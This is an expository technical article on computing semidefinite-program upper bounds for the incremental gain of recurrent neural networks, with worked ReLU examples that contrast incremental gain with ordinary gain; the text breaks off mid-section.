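# Semidefinite upper bounds on the incremental gain of trained recurrent neural networks

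## Recurrent networks, changes to their inputs, and semidefinite programs

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and stores information about earlier elements in a vector called its state. Engineers train such networks to predict the behaviour of a plant from its sensor readings, or to sort recordings into classes. Sensors make errors and people tamper with recordings, so users of these networks want to know how much a small change in the input can change the output. One measure of this is the incremental gain, the largest factor by which the network can magnify the difference between two input sequences. Computing it exactly is impractical for most trained networks, but engineers can use semidefinite programming, a branch of convex optimisation, to compute an upper bound on it from the trained weights.

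### The update and its outputs

At each step the basic recurrent network computes

```
x⁺ = φ(Wx + Uu + b)
y  = W_y x⁺ + b_y
```

Here u is the input at that step, x the state before it, x⁺ the state after it, and y the output. Training sets the weight matrices W, U and W_y and the bias vectors b and b_y, which then stay fixed. The activation φ is a scalar function applied to each component separately, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), φ(v) = max(0, v), or the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. Some papers compute the output from x instead of x⁺, which delays every output by one step but does not change the incremental gain.

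*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) distinguishes two ways of using a recurrent network's outputs. A sequence-to-sequence model produces an output at every step, and all of them matter, while in a sequence-to-point model only one output matters, usually the last. The paper's test case is a network that receives the inflows to three connected water tanks, second by second, and predicts the water levels. An operator watching the tanks would care about every prediction. A classifier that labels a bearing worn or sound from a few seconds of vibration would instead compute a score for each label at the end and choose the label with the higher score.

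### Small changes, and the worst of them

For the tank predictor, a small input change might be a flow meter that reads slightly high. For the bearing classifier it might be a faint hum on the recording. The usual measure of size is the ℓ2 norm of the sequence of changes,

```
‖u‖ = √(|u₀|² + |u₁|² + |u₂|² + …)
```

where |·| is the ordinary Euclidean length of a vector. A meter error of 0.01 at each of 100 steps has norm 0.1, and so does a single error of 0.1 at one step. A guarantee stated in this norm treats the two alike, which may or may not suit the application.

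The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest L for which |f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L|a − b| holds for every a and b. Any larger number also satisfies the inequality and is a Lipschitz bound. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes the Lipschitz property as a direct measure of a network's sensitivity to input perturbations. The incremental gain of a recurrent network is the Lipschitz constant of its map from whole input sequences to whole output sequences, in ℓ2 norms and from a fixed initial state. If the network is a classifier, a bound on its incremental gain gives a size of input change below which its label cannot change.

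Hamelbeck and Schiffer prefer to study one output at a time, because they think the whole-sequence ratio can hide sensitivity. In their two-step example, the input changes by 4 and then 3, and the output by 5 and then 0. The ratio of norms is 5/5 = 1, although the first output moved 1.25 times as far as the only input that could have affected it. The ratio for that pair of sequences does hide sensitivity, but the Lipschitz constant does not, because it is the worst ratio over all pairs. If we keep the first input change and drop the second, the first output still moves by 5, since it cannot depend on a later input, and the ratio is now at least 5/4. The same argument works at any step, so the whole-sequence constant is never smaller than the constant for a single output, and an upper bound on it holds for both the classifier and the predictor. The whole-sequence constant can be much larger,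 though, since it adds up the effects on all the outputs.

The obvious way to estimate any of these constants is to try some input changes and keep the largest ratio. Hamelbeck and Schiffer did this with ten million random samples, drawing inputs uniformly between −1 and 1 and adding small Gaussian noise. They also ran a directed search, using gradient ascent to adjust both the input sequence and its perturbation. Averaged over 100 trained networks, the estimates from random sampling were consistently lower than those from the directed search, and the gap grew with sequence length.

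Geometry accounts for much of that. Three inflows over 100 steps give an input of 300 numbers. If the output were just a weighted sum of them, a typical random change would have about 6% of the effect of the worst change of the same size, and even the largest effect among ten million random changes would reach only about 30%. The networks' worst cases were also quite specific. In the 100-step example that Hamelbeck and Schiffer plot, the two inputs match at first and differ only near the end, where they can still affect the final output.

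Directed search does better, but it still gives only a lower bound on the true constant. However many pairs of inputs are tried, they show only that the constant is at least as large as the largest gain found. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks*, also search by gradient ascent and treat the result as a lower bound.

Sampling can find the true value. For a small feed-forward network in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024), the largest ratio among ten million sampled pairs and the best semidefinite upper bound were both 1.1817, to the digits reported. Without that upper bound, we wouldn't know that the sampling had succeeded. A weaker semidefinite bound on the same network was 1.2528, and with that bound alone we couldn't tell whether the gap came from the sampling or the bound.

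Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is impractical in general. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021) point out in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* that the problem is NP-hard even for feed-forward networks, so the worst-case running time of every known exact algorithm grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network.

### Slope-restricted activations

An upper bound has to cover infinitely many pairs of inputs at once, so it needs some fact about the activation that holds for every pair. The standard one is slope restriction:

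```
0 ≤ (φ(a) − φ(b)) / (a − b) ≤ 1    whenever a ≠ b
```

Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain geometrically, in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*, that the line through any two points on the graph of the ReLU function has a slope between 0 and 1.

For ReLU, the difference quotient between inputs a and b always lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 if both inputs are positive and 0 if both are negative. If a is positive and b is negative, it is a/(a − b), which is between 0 and 1 because the denominator exceeds the numerator. The same bounds hold for tanh because its derivative, 1/cosh²(v), is always above 0 and at most 1, and by the mean value theorem every difference quotient equals the derivative at some point between the two inputs. They also hold for the sigmoid, whose derivative is positive and never exceeds 1/4. They do not hold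 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, which decreases slightly before it increases and so has some negative slopes.

Write Δv = a − b and Δw = φ(a) − φ(b). The two-sided condition is then equivalent to a single inequality,

```
Δw (Δv − Δw) ≥ 0
```

because the quotient s = Δw/Δv lies in [0,1] exactly when s(1 − s) ≥ 0. The inequality is quadratic in the differences, and that is the form a semidefinite program can use.

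### The feedback form

The next step is to separate the activations from everything linear. Collect the inputs of all activations in a vector v and their outputs in a vector w. The network becomes

```
x⁺ = A x  + B₁ w  + B₂ u  + b_x
v  = C₁ x + D₁₁ w + D₁₂ u + b_v
y  = C₂ x + D₂₁ w + D₂₂ u + b_y
w  = φ(v)
```

The first three lines are a linear system (with constant offsets), and the fourth closes a loop around it. Control theorists know the arrangement as Lurye or Lur'e form. For the basic network above, most of the matrices are trivial:

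| Matrix | Connects | Value in the basic network |
|---|---|---|
| A | old state to new state | 0 |
| B₁ | activation outputs to new state | I |
| B₂ | input to new state | 0 |
| C₁ | old state to activation inputs | W |
| D₁₁ | activation outputs to activation inputs, within one step | 0 |
| D₁₂ | input to activation inputs | U |
| C₂ | old state to output | 0 |
| D₂₁ | activation outputs to output | W_y |
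| D₂₂ | input to output | 0 |

The biases are b_x = 0 and b_v = b, with b_y unchanged. Subtracting one trajectory from another cancels them from the linear equations. The form also covers many systems besides the basic network, including linear systems and networks with several layers. It does not directly cover the long short-term memory network (LSTM), because an LSTM multiplies activation outputs together, and a product of two signals is neither linear nor a scalar activation.

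In a two-layer recurrent network, the second layer may read what the first has computed in the same step. The first layer's part of w then enters the second layer's part of v, and D₁₁ is no longer zero. Its nonzero entries all lie below the diagonal, so one can still compute the activations in order. If D₁₁ also has nonzero entries on or above the diagonal, w may depend on itself, and v = C₁x + D₁₁φ(v) + D₁₂u + b_v must be solved for v. The network is well-posed if this equation has exactly one solution v for every x and u.

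For a single ReLU neuron, the equation w = max(0, 2w + c) can have no solution or more than one. With c = 1 there is no solution, because w = 0 would require c ≤ 0, and w = 2w + 1 gives w = −1, which ReLU cannot output. With c = −1 there are two solutions, w = 0 and w = 1. Replacing the 2 with any number below 1 gives exactly one solution for every c.

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, prove a general version. For slope-restricted activations the loop is well-posed if some diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries makes

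```
M = 2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ
```

positive definite, meaning that zᵀMz > 0 for every nonzero vector z. For one neuron this is just d < 1. Uniqueness takes two lines. Two solutions for the same x and u would differ by Δv = D₁₁Δw, and slope restriction, with weight 2Λ, gives 2ΔwᵀΛ(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0. But the left side equals −ΔwᵀMΔw, which is negative unless Δw = 0. Existence needs a separate argument, which they supply by showing that the solution minimises a strongly convex function. The simpler condition in *LMI hierarchies for stability analysis of ReLU feedback systems* (2024) is that D₁₁ have norm below 1. It is sufficient too, but it rules out harmless cases such as d = −5.

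### Matrix inequalities and semidefinite programs

A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite, written M ⪰ 0, if zᵀMz ≥ 0 for every vector z. It is negative semidefinite if −M is positive semidefinite. A symmetric 2-by-2 matrix with diagonal entries p and r and off-diagonal entry q is positive semidefinite exactly when p ≥ 0, r ≥ 0 and pr ≥ q², and positive definite exactly when p > 0 and pr > q².

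A linear matrix inequality (LMI) requires a matrix to be semidefinite when its entries are affine functions of some unknowns, that is, sums of constants and multiples of the unknowns. The well-posedness condition is one (in its strict version), with the entries of Λ as unknowns. Suppose D₁₁ has a single nonzero entry, a 4 in the upper right corner. One neuron feeds another and nothing comes back, so the loop is plainly well-posed. With Λ = I the matrix is

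```
[  2  −4 ]
[ −4   2 ]
```

and it fails the test, since 2·2 < 16. With Λ = diag(1, 5) the lower right entry becomes 10, and 2·10 > 16. The freedom to choose Λ is what makes the condition useful here.

A semidefinite program (SDP) minimises a linear function of the unknowns subject to LMIs. Vandenberghe and Boyd (1996), in *Semidefinite Programming*, explain why SDPs are tractable. The constraint is nonlinear and nonsmooth but convex, meaning that the average of two feasible points is also feasible, so every local minimum is global. Interior-point methods, which move through the inside of the feasible region, solve SDPs in polynomial time, but large SDPs still take a lot of computation. Revay and colleagues, in the equilibrium-network paper, found computation a major bottleneck even at around a hundred activations when LMIs have to hold throughout training.

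Here is a bound small enough to compute by hand. Take one neuron without memory, y = 2φ(u), and look for a number ρ such that Δy² ≤ ρΔu² for every pair of inputs. Since Δv = Δu and Δy = 2Δw, it is enough to find a λ ≥ 0 with

```
ρΔu² − 4Δw² ≥ 2λ Δw (Δu − Δw)    for all real numbers Δu and Δw
```

For differences that the neuron can actually produce, slope restriction makes the right side nonnegative. The left side is then nonnegative too, and |Δy| ≤ √ρ |Δu|. Moving everything to the left gives an LMI in ρ and λ:

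```
[  ρ      −λ    ]
[ −λ    2λ − 4  ]  ⪰ 0
```

By the 2-by-2 test, λ must exceed 2 and ρ must be at least λ²/(2λ − 4). At λ = 10, the smallest allowed ρ is 6.25, which gives a Lipschitz bound of 2.5. At λ = 3, it is 4.5, which gives a bound of about 2.12. The minimum is at λ = 4, where ρ = 4 and the bound is 2. The program minimises ρ, the square of the bound, because ρ enters the matrix linearly.

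The argument holds for any feasible ρ, not only the smallest. The pair λ = 10, ρ = 6.25 proves that 2.5 is a valid bound, although the optimum gives the tighter bound of 2. Hamelbeck and Schiffer rely on the same property in their program for recurrent networks, where every feasible ρ bounds the square of the Lipschitz constant. A solver that stops early therefore still produces a valid bound, provided that its final matrix is semidefinite. This is worth checking because rounding can leave an eigenvalue slightly on the wrong side of zero.

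The optimum is the smallest bound that this kind of proof can give using only the slope restriction on φ, so it can exceed the network's true Lipschitz constant. For example, consider the two-neuron network y = φ(u) − φ(−u). With tanh, this is y = 2 tanh(u), whose Lipschitz constant is 2 because its slope at zero is 2. With ReLU, it is y = u, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The semidefinite program with one multiplier per neuron returns 2 for both networks, because their weights are identical and both activations have slopes in [0,1]. This bound is exact for tanh but twice the true value for ReLU.

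## Incremental gain and ordinary gain

Control engineers use "gain" for two quantities. The incremental gain compares two trajectories of a network with each other, while the ordinary gain compares one trajectory with zero. They are equal for linear systems, so someone used to linear control can easily bound the wrong one for a neural network. A network with a single ReLU neuron can have an ordinary gain of 1 but an incremental gain of 10, or no finite incremental gain.

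### The two definitions

Both definitions use ‖y‖_T, the ℓ2 norm of a sequence up to and including step T. In the definition that Revay and colleagues gave in 2020, a network has an incremental gain bound γ if

```
‖yᵃ − yᵇ‖_T² ≤ γ² ‖uᵃ − uᵇ‖_T² + d(a, b)
```

for all initial states a and b, all input sequences uᵃ and uᵇ, and all T. The function d is nonnegative, depends only on the two initial states, and satisfies d(a, a) = 0. The incremental gain is the smallest γ that works when the initial states are equal, in which case the extra term vanishes.

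The inequality must hold at every T, so one gain value applies to sequences of every length. It also applies to inputs that never die out, such as a nonzero constant, whose norm over infinite time is infinite. The extra term d(a, b) accounts for different starting states and does not grow with T. If the two inputs are identical, the squared output differences add up to at most d(a, b) over a run of any length, so the outputs must approach each other.

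The ordinary gain is the smallest γ for which

```
‖y‖_T ≤ γ ‖u‖_T
```

holds for every input and every T, starting from x₀ = 0. Many papers call it the induced ℓ2 gain or the induced ℓ2 norm. If zero input from the zero state produces zero output, then setting uᵇ = 0 turns the incremental inequality into the ordinary one, so the ordinary gain is never the larger of the two. Waitman, Massioni and colleagues (2016), in *Incremental analysis of nonlinear systems with efficient methods for piecewise-affine systems*, set out both definitions for continuous-time systems with this zero response, and note that a finite incremental gain then implies a finite ordinary gain.

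### Linear systems, biases and activations

For a linear system x⁺ = Ax + Bu, y = Cx + Du, write L(u) for the output sequence that the input u produces from the zero state. From any other initial state, the output is L(u) plus a term that depends only on that state. Two trajectories with the same initial state share this term, so their outputs differ by

```
L(u) − L(v) = L(u − v)
```

The ratio for the pair u, v is therefore the ratio for the single input u − v. Every sequence is the difference of some pair, so the largest ratio, and hence the gain, is the same under both definitions. Miller (2025), in *Incremental Gain Computation and Regulation of Discrete-time Positive Luré Systems*, warns that the two gains may differ when the system contains nonlinearities.

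Adding a constant bias to the linear system can make the two gains differ. The incremental gain does not change, because the bias cancels when one trajectory is subtracted from another. But zero input may now produce a nonzero output, and then the ordinary gain is infinite.

With activations, the proof fails because φ(a) − φ(b) does not generally equal φ(a − b). For ReLU, φ(3) − φ(2) = 1 but φ(−2) − φ(−3) = 0, although the inputs differ by 1 in both cases. The effect of a perturbation therefore depends on where the trajectory is when the perturbation arrives, but the ordinary gain measures only departures from zero.

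### A network with gains 1 and 10

Consider the one-neuron network

```
x⁺ = ReLU(−0.9x + u),   y = x,   x₀ = 0
```

The network's state is never negative, so the feedback term −0.9x can only lower the next state, and 0 ≤ x⁺ ≤ max(0, u) ≤ |u|. Squaring and summing over time gives ‖y‖_T ≤ ‖u‖_T, so the ordinary gain is at most 1. The input 1, 0, 0, … produces the output 0, 1, 0, 0, …, so the gain is exactly 1.

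Now hold the input at 1.9. The state is x_t = 1 − (−0.9)ᵗ, which runs 0, 1.9, 0.19, 1.729, … and settles at 1. The argument of the ReLU never falls below 0.19. If a perturbation shifts that argument by less than 0.19, the ReLU passes it unchanged on both trajectories, and the difference between them obeys a linear equation:

```
Δx⁺ = −0.9Δx + Δu
```

Choose Δu_t = 0.01(−r)ᵗ with r a little below 1, a perturbation that alternates in sign and decays slowly. The feedback reverses the sign of the existing difference at every step. The perturbation reverses at the same pace, so the two always reinforce each other. The state difference stays below 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, which keeps the ReLU active. Summing the geometric series over an unlimited run gives

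```
‖Δy‖² / ‖Δu‖² = (1 + 0.9r) / (0.19(1 − 0.9r))
```

| r | ‖Δy‖ / ‖Δu‖ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.7 |
| 0.9 | 7.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 |
| 0.999 | 9.95 |

As r approaches 1, the squared ratio approaches 1.9/0.019 = 100, so the ratio approaches 10. No pair of inputs gives a ratio above 10. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so |Δx⁺| ≤ 0.9|Δx| + |Δu|. The triangle inequality then gives ‖Δx‖_T ≤ 0.9‖Δx‖_T + ‖Δu‖_T, which rearranges to ‖Δx‖_T ≤ 10‖Δu‖_T. The incremental gain is therefore exactly 10, and the semidefinite program in the next section returns the same value.

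Suppose a sensor with a constant reading of 1.9 picks up an alternating error of norm 0.01. The output can change by almost 0.1, although the ordinary gain, taken as a measure of sensitivity, would suggest a change of at most 0.01. When the state is near zero, the ReLU cuts off every negative swing, so an alternating signal cannot build up. A constant positive input keeps the state above the cut-off, so the oscillation persists.

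A bias can also make the ReLU's argument positive. If the network computes ReLU(−0.9x + u + 1.9), its incremental gain is still 10, but its ordinary gain is infinite because its output settles at 1 under zero input. One could measure the state from this equilibrium, but the activation then becomes ReLU(v + 1) − 1. This function passes small negative arguments unchanged, so a bound that relies on special properties of ReLU no longer applies.

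### Contraction and the stability of one equilibrium

A network is contracting if the effect of its initial state fades at a geometric rate under every input. For some K ≥ 1 and α < 1, any two trajectories with the same input satisfy

```
|xᵃ_t − xᵇ_t| ≤ K αᵗ |a − b|
```

The network above contracts with K = 1 and α = 0.9. *R2DN* (2025), a paper on training networks that contract by construction, defines contraction and the incremental gain bound as separate properties. *BoBDeLaN* (2026), a paper on robot control, notes that contraction alone does not quantify sensitivity to different inputs. For example, the network x⁺ = ReLU(−0.9x + 1000u) contracts at the same rate as the first network, but its incremental gain is 10,000.

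Contraction does guarantee a finite gain from input to state if the one-step update is Lipschitz in the input, say with constant L. To see this, change the input one element at a time. A change at step s moves the next state by at most L|Δu_s|. From then on the two trajectories share the same input, so the displacement shrinks at the rate α. Adding up the displacements gives

```
‖Δx‖_T ≤ (K L / (1 − α)) ‖Δu‖_T
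```

For the example, this is exactly 10. *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025) gives a related result, called incremental input-to-state stability, which bounds the distance between two states by a term that depends on their initial distance and decays over time, plus a term that depends on the difference between the inputs.

The converse, that a finite incremental gain makes trajectories under a common input converge, needs more assumptions because a gain concerns only the outputs. The system x⁺ = 2x, y = u has incremental gain 1 even though trajectories from different initial states diverge, since the output does not depend on the state. Waitman and colleagues rule out such cases, and so prove the converse, by requiring that inputs can reach every state and that differences between states show up in the output. The strict matrix inequalities that Revay and colleagues use to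 prove their gain bound also prove contraction.

Stability of one equilibrium is a much weaker property because it concerns trajectories under a single constant input, usually zero. For each constant input, a contracting network has exactly one equilibrium, and all trajectories converge to it. But stability under zero input does not imply stability under any other constant input. Koelewijn and Tóth (2021), in *Incremental Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, trace the problem to the classical framework, which measures stored energy relative to a single point. Stability at that point implies stability at the equilibria for other constant inputs if the system is linear, but it need not if the system is nonlinear.

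Changing one weight in the example shows how far apart the properties can be. Let

```
x⁺ = ReLU(−2x + u),   y = x
```

Under zero input, the state reaches zero within two steps from any starting point. The ordinary gain is again exactly 1, by the same argument. But under a constant input of 3, the state runs 0, 3, 0, 3, …. If the input starts one step late, as 0, 3, 3, 3, …, the state runs 0, 0, 3, 0, 3, …. The two inputs differ by 3 at only one step, while the outputs differ by 3 at every step after the start. Up to step T, the norm of the output difference is √T times the norm of the input difference, so the incremental gain is infinite.

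### Forced systems without a finite incremental gain

In *Multiplier analysis of Lurye systems with power signals*, Heath and Carrasco (2024) saw the same effect in a loop with two states and one saturation, which passes values between −1 and 1 and clips the rest. They compared the loop's responses to a step of height 2.7 and to the same step delayed by one sample, at three values of a parameter g that scales the feedback. At g = 0.6 and g = 0.8, the difference between the two responses died out. At g = 1, both responses oscillated indefinitely, and the incremental ratio grew without limit as the sequences lengthened, although the ordinary gain was at most about 31.

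A further simulation at g = 1 included faint noise and an input that switched between 0 and 2.7. The first two pulses set off an oscillation, but the third did not.

Heath and Carrasco knew of no such example with a small ordinary gain. The ReLU network with weight −2 has an ordinary gain of 1, but it falls outside the class they studied because their stability guarantees also cover the linear activation φ(v) = v, which would make that network unstable.

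How much the difference between incremental and ordinary gain matters depends on the input. The control theorist George Zames argued in 1966 that a well-behaved system needs a continuous input-output map, because otherwise noise could change its output drastically. Heath, Das and Carrasco (2025), in *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities*, show that a finite ordinary gain is enough to prevent this for some inputs. They measure persistent signals by their power, the long-run average of the squared signal. The output y up to time T depends only on the input u up to T, so ‖y‖_T ≤ h‖u‖_T for an ordinary gain bound h. Dividing by √T and letting T grow shows that h also bounds the ratio of the output's root-mean-square value to the input's. Therefore, if the intended input dies out, weak persistent noise leaves only a weak persistent output.

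When the intended input settles at a nonzero constant, as a step does, the gain has to be measured around the corresponding steady output. Heath and colleagues call the largest such gain, over all constants, the offset gain. They prove that certain bounds on the ordinary gain, obtained with dynamic multipliers (which link different time steps), also hold for the offset gain. These bounds must not assume that the activation is odd, meaning φ(−v) = −φ(v), because shifting an odd function generally destroys its symmetry. For their discrete-time loop at g = 0.9, the best reported bound was 12.42 around zero and 121.28 around an arbitrary constant. At g = 1, they had a bound of 31.74 around zero but none for the offset gain.

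Periodic inputs cause the most trouble. Heath and colleagues revisit a loop, published by Fromion and Safonov in 2004, that has a finite ordinary gain but can settle into either of two periodic responses to a sine wave, depending on its initial state. They also replace the loop's saturation with a dead zone, which outputs zero until its argument passes a threshold. With this change, some simulated responses repeated only once every three input periods.

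The discrete-time loop behaved even more erratically. With a dead zone and an input that repeated every five steps, it settled into a five-step cycle at g = 0.7, but at g = 0.9 it had not settled after a million steps. The estimated Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby states separate, was 0.012, and a positive value indicates chaos. The authors know of no earlier example of chaotic behaviour in a loop with a guaranteed finite ordinary gain. The simulation cannot exclude a very long cycle, but in either case the response did not follow the period of the input.

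A finite incremental gain excludes all of this, at least under the reachability and observability conditions above. A constant input then has one constant response that attracts every trajectory, and a periodic input has one periodic response with the same period. This matters for a predictor such as the water-tank network, whose inflows may rise and fall all day. The power results do not cover such inputs because they compare the output with zero or a constant, rather than with the output that the same inflows would have produced without noise.

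### Papers that bound only the ordinary gain

Many papers on the "gain" or "performance" of recurrent networks bound only the ordinary gain. The ordinary gain suits a controller meant to return a plant to rest, because the designer wants to know how far a disturbance pushes the plant from zero. Vahedi Noori and colleagues (2024) had such controllers in mind when they studied the stability and performance of ReLU networks. They define performance as the gain from a zero initial state, in a network without biases, and stability as convergence to x = 0 under zero input. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, keep both definitions and tighten the bounds. The ordinary gain of x⁺ = ReLU(−0.9x + u) is exactly 1.

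The practice goes back at least to Chu and Glover (1999), in *Bounds of the induced norm and model reduction errors*, who used linear matrix inequalities to bound the induced norm of discrete-time systems in which one scalar nonlinearity repeats, as in a recurrent network. Their storage functions, which bound how much past input can still affect the output, use a diagonally dominant matrix P. In each row of such a matrix, the diagonal entry is at least as large as the absolute values of the other entries combined. For an odd activation with slopes in [0,1], such as tanh, this ensures that

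```
φ(z)ᵀ P φ(z) ≤ zᵀ P z    for every vector z
```

so applying the activations never increases the stored quantity. The inequality relies on every neuron applying the same function to its own argument. It can fail for differences between two trajectories, because each neuron's difference quotient may then take a different value in [0,1]. Chu took up the incremental gain of recurrent networks separately, in 2002.

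## Computing an upper bound from the weights

The incremental gain is a worst case over infinitely many pairs of input sequences, but a single matrix inequality built from the weights is enough to bound it. In an early paper, *Bounds of the incremental gain for discrete-time recurrent neural networks*, Chu (2002) bounded the gain for a class of these networks by solving simple optimisation problems subject to linear matrix inequalities (LMIs). Chu first allowed arbitrary inputs, then extended the method to inputs of small norm. The paper also covers a control problem in which a feed-forward network makes the output of a recurrent network track a set of trajectories, and the designer chooses the feedback and feedforward gains to minimise the incremental gain of a related system.

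The derivation below largely follows the one that Revay and colleagues published in 2020.

### Subtracting two trajectories

Run the network on two inputs, uᵃ and uᵇ, and subtract the second run from the first. The biases cancel, which leaves

```
Δx⁺ = A Δx  + B₁ Δw  + B₂ Δu
Δv  = C₁ Δx + D₁₁ Δw + D₁₂ Δu
Δy  = C₂ Δx + D₂₁ Δw + D₂₂ Δu
```

The activation equation w = φ(v) does not reduce to an equation between Δw and Δv, but slope restriction gives an inequality for each neuron i:

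```
Δwᵢ (Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0
```

Multiply it by 2λᵢ, where λᵢ is any nonnegative number, and add over the neurons. With Λ for the diagonal matrix of the λᵢ, the result is the diagonal incremental quadratic constraint:

```
2 Δwᵀ Λ (Δv − Δw) ≥ 0
```

The inequality holds for every choice of nonnegative λᵢ, so the semidefinite program can minimize the bound over these values. An off-diagonal entry in Λ would multiply one neuron's Δw by another neuron's Δv − Δw, and slope restriction alone does not determine the sign of that product.

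Revay and colleagues allow slopes in [0, β] for any β, which changes the inequality to Δwᵢ(βΔvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0. For the sigmoid, β = 1/4 is valid and gives a tighter bound than β = 1.

### The dissipation inequality and its proof

The state carries the effect of one step's input difference into later steps. To keep track of it, take the storage function V(Δx) = ΔxᵀPΔx with P ⪰ 0, and look for P, Λ and γ such that

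```
V(Δx⁺) − V(Δx) + |Δy|² − γ²|Δu|² + 2ΔwᵀΛ(Δv − Δw) ≤ 0
```

for all vectors Δx, Δw and Δu. In this inequality Δx⁺, Δv and Δy stand for the linear expressions above.

For differences that the network can actually produce, the last term on the left is nonnegative. The rest of the left side must then be at most zero:

```
V(Δx⁺) − V(Δx) ≤ γ²|Δu|² − |Δy|²
```

Control engineers call this an incremental dissipation inequality. Write it out for the steps 0 to T and add. Each V on the left cancels against its neighbour except the last and the first, so

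```
V(Δx_{T+1}) − V(Δx₀) ≤ γ²‖Δu‖_T² − ‖Δy‖_T²
```

Since V is never negative, we can drop V(Δx_{T+1}) and rearrange:

```
‖Δy‖_T² ≤ γ²‖Δu‖_T² + V(Δx₀)
```

This is the definition of an incremental gain bound, with d(a, b) = (a − b)ᵀP(a − b). The last term is zero when the initial states are equal. P, Λ and γ do not depend on the sequence length T, so one solution proves the bound for every length.

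Without the multiplier term, the proof would almost always fail. The inequality would have to hold for every Δw, including a large Δw with Δx and Δu both zero, where V(Δx⁺) + |Δy|² is usually positive. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (Manchester, Revay and Wang, 2021) describes multipliers as a way to replace a conditional statement with an unconditional one. The conditional statement is hard to check because it covers only differences that obey the network's equations. The unconditional statement covers all vectors, so a solver can check it as a matrix inequality, but it is also stronger and can fail for a value of γ that is a valid bound.

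### The matrix inequality

The left side of the unconditional inequality is a quadratic function of Δx, Δw and Δu stacked into one vector, so it is nonpositive everywhere exactly when its matrix is negative semidefinite. Let G = [A B₁ B₂] and H = [C₂ D₂₁ D₂₂]. The condition is

```
                 [ P  0   0  ]   [ 0     C₁ᵀΛ                  0    ]
GᵀPG  +  HᵀH  −  [ 0  0   0  ] + [ ΛC₁   ΛD₁₁ + D₁₁ᵀΛ − 2Λ    ΛD₁₂ ]  ⪯ 0
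                 [ 0  0  γ²I ]   [ 0     D₁₂ᵀΛ                 0    ]
```

For the basic network x⁺ = φ(Wx + Uu + b), y = W_y x⁺ + b_y, most of this disappears:

```
[ −P        WᵀΛ               0   ]
[ ΛW    P + W_yᵀW_y − 2Λ      ΛU  ]  ⪯ 0
[ 0         UᵀΛ             −γ²I  ]
```

The weights are known, so every entry of the matrix is affine in the unknowns P, Λ and γ². The semidefinite program minimises γ² subject to this LMI, P ⪰ 0 and λᵢ ≥ 0. The square root of the optimal value is the gain bound. If the network has no state, the program reduces to LipSDP, the standard semidefinite bound for feed-forward networks.

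Whether the program finds any finite bound depends mainly on the recurrent weights W. Suppose that some P and Λ make the smaller matrix

```
[ −P       WᵀΛ    ]
[ ΛW     P − 2Λ   ]
```

negative definite. Multiplying both by a large enough constant outweighs the output term W_yᵀW_y, and a large enough γ² then takes care of the input column. The weights U and W_y therefore affect the size of the bound, but in this case they cannot prevent one from existing. Revay and colleagues use the same argument to prove that their contracting networks have a finite gain.

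### One neuron, by hand

Take x⁺ = φ(ax + bu) with output y = x and b ≠ 0. Both P and Λ are now numbers, p and λ, and the LMI is

```
[ 1 − p     aλ        0   ]
[  aλ     p − 2λ     bλ   ]  ⪯ 0
[  0        bλ      −γ²   ]
```

For a given Δw, the quadratic function is largest at Δx = aλΔw/(p − 1) and Δu = bλΔw/γ², provided that p > 1. Substituting these values leaves a multiple of Δw², whose coefficient must not be positive:

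```
p − 2λ + a²λ²/(p − 1) + b²λ²/γ² ≤ 0
```

Dividing by λ² and rearranging gives

```
b²/γ² ≤ 2/λ − p/λ² − a²/(p − 1)
```

To make γ small, make the right side large. As a function of 1/λ, the first two terms peak at λ = p, where they add up to 1/p. That leaves 1/p − a²/(p − 1), which is largest when (p − 1)/p = |a|. Hence

```
P = Λ = 1/(1 − |a|),     γ = |b|/(1 − |a|)
```

With a = −0.9 and b = 1, this gives P = Λ = 10 and γ = 10. That is the exact incremental gain of the ReLU network x⁺ = ReLU(−0.9x + u), whose ordinary gain is only 1. Other values of P also prove bounds for this network, but weaker ones:

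| P = Λ | Smallest γ it proves |
|---|---|
| 5 | none |
| 6 | 14.6 |
| 8 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 23.5 |

At the optimum, the left side of the dissipation inequality becomes a negative sum of squares, which anyone can confirm by expanding it:

```
10Δw² − 10Δx² + Δx² − 100Δu² + 20Δw(−0.9Δx + Δu − Δw)
    = −9(Δx + Δw)² − (Δw − 10Δu)²
```

The worst perturbation can also be read from the right side, which is zero only when Δw = −Δx and Δu = Δw/10. Since Δw is the next state difference, the state difference must change sign at every step without shrinking, and the input difference must have the same sign as the next state difference and a tenth of its size. The slowly decaying alternating perturbations in the earlier example approach this pattern.

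If two trajectories currently differ by Δx and receive the same input from now on, their squared output differences add up to at most Δx²/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3Δx². With P = 10, the storage function is 10Δx², nearly twice as large, because it must also allow for later input differences that reinforce the existing state difference.

The bound is also exact for tanh, because tanh behaves like the identity near zero and the linear system x⁺ = −0.9x + u has gain 10. It is far from exact for the sigmoid, because the same calculation with β = 1/4 gives β|b|/(1 − β|a|), or about 0.32.

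If |a| ≥ 1, no p satisfies the LMI for any γ. This is correct for a ReLU neuron, because its incremental gain is then infinite, as in the earlier example with a = −2. So for a single ReLU neuron, the program finds a bound whenever a finite one exists, but this does not hold for larger networks.

### Diagonal storage matrices

In the one-neuron solution P and Λ are equal, and the same choice is useful in larger networks. Suppose that P is diagonal and set Λ = P. For the basic network, neuron i then contributes

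```
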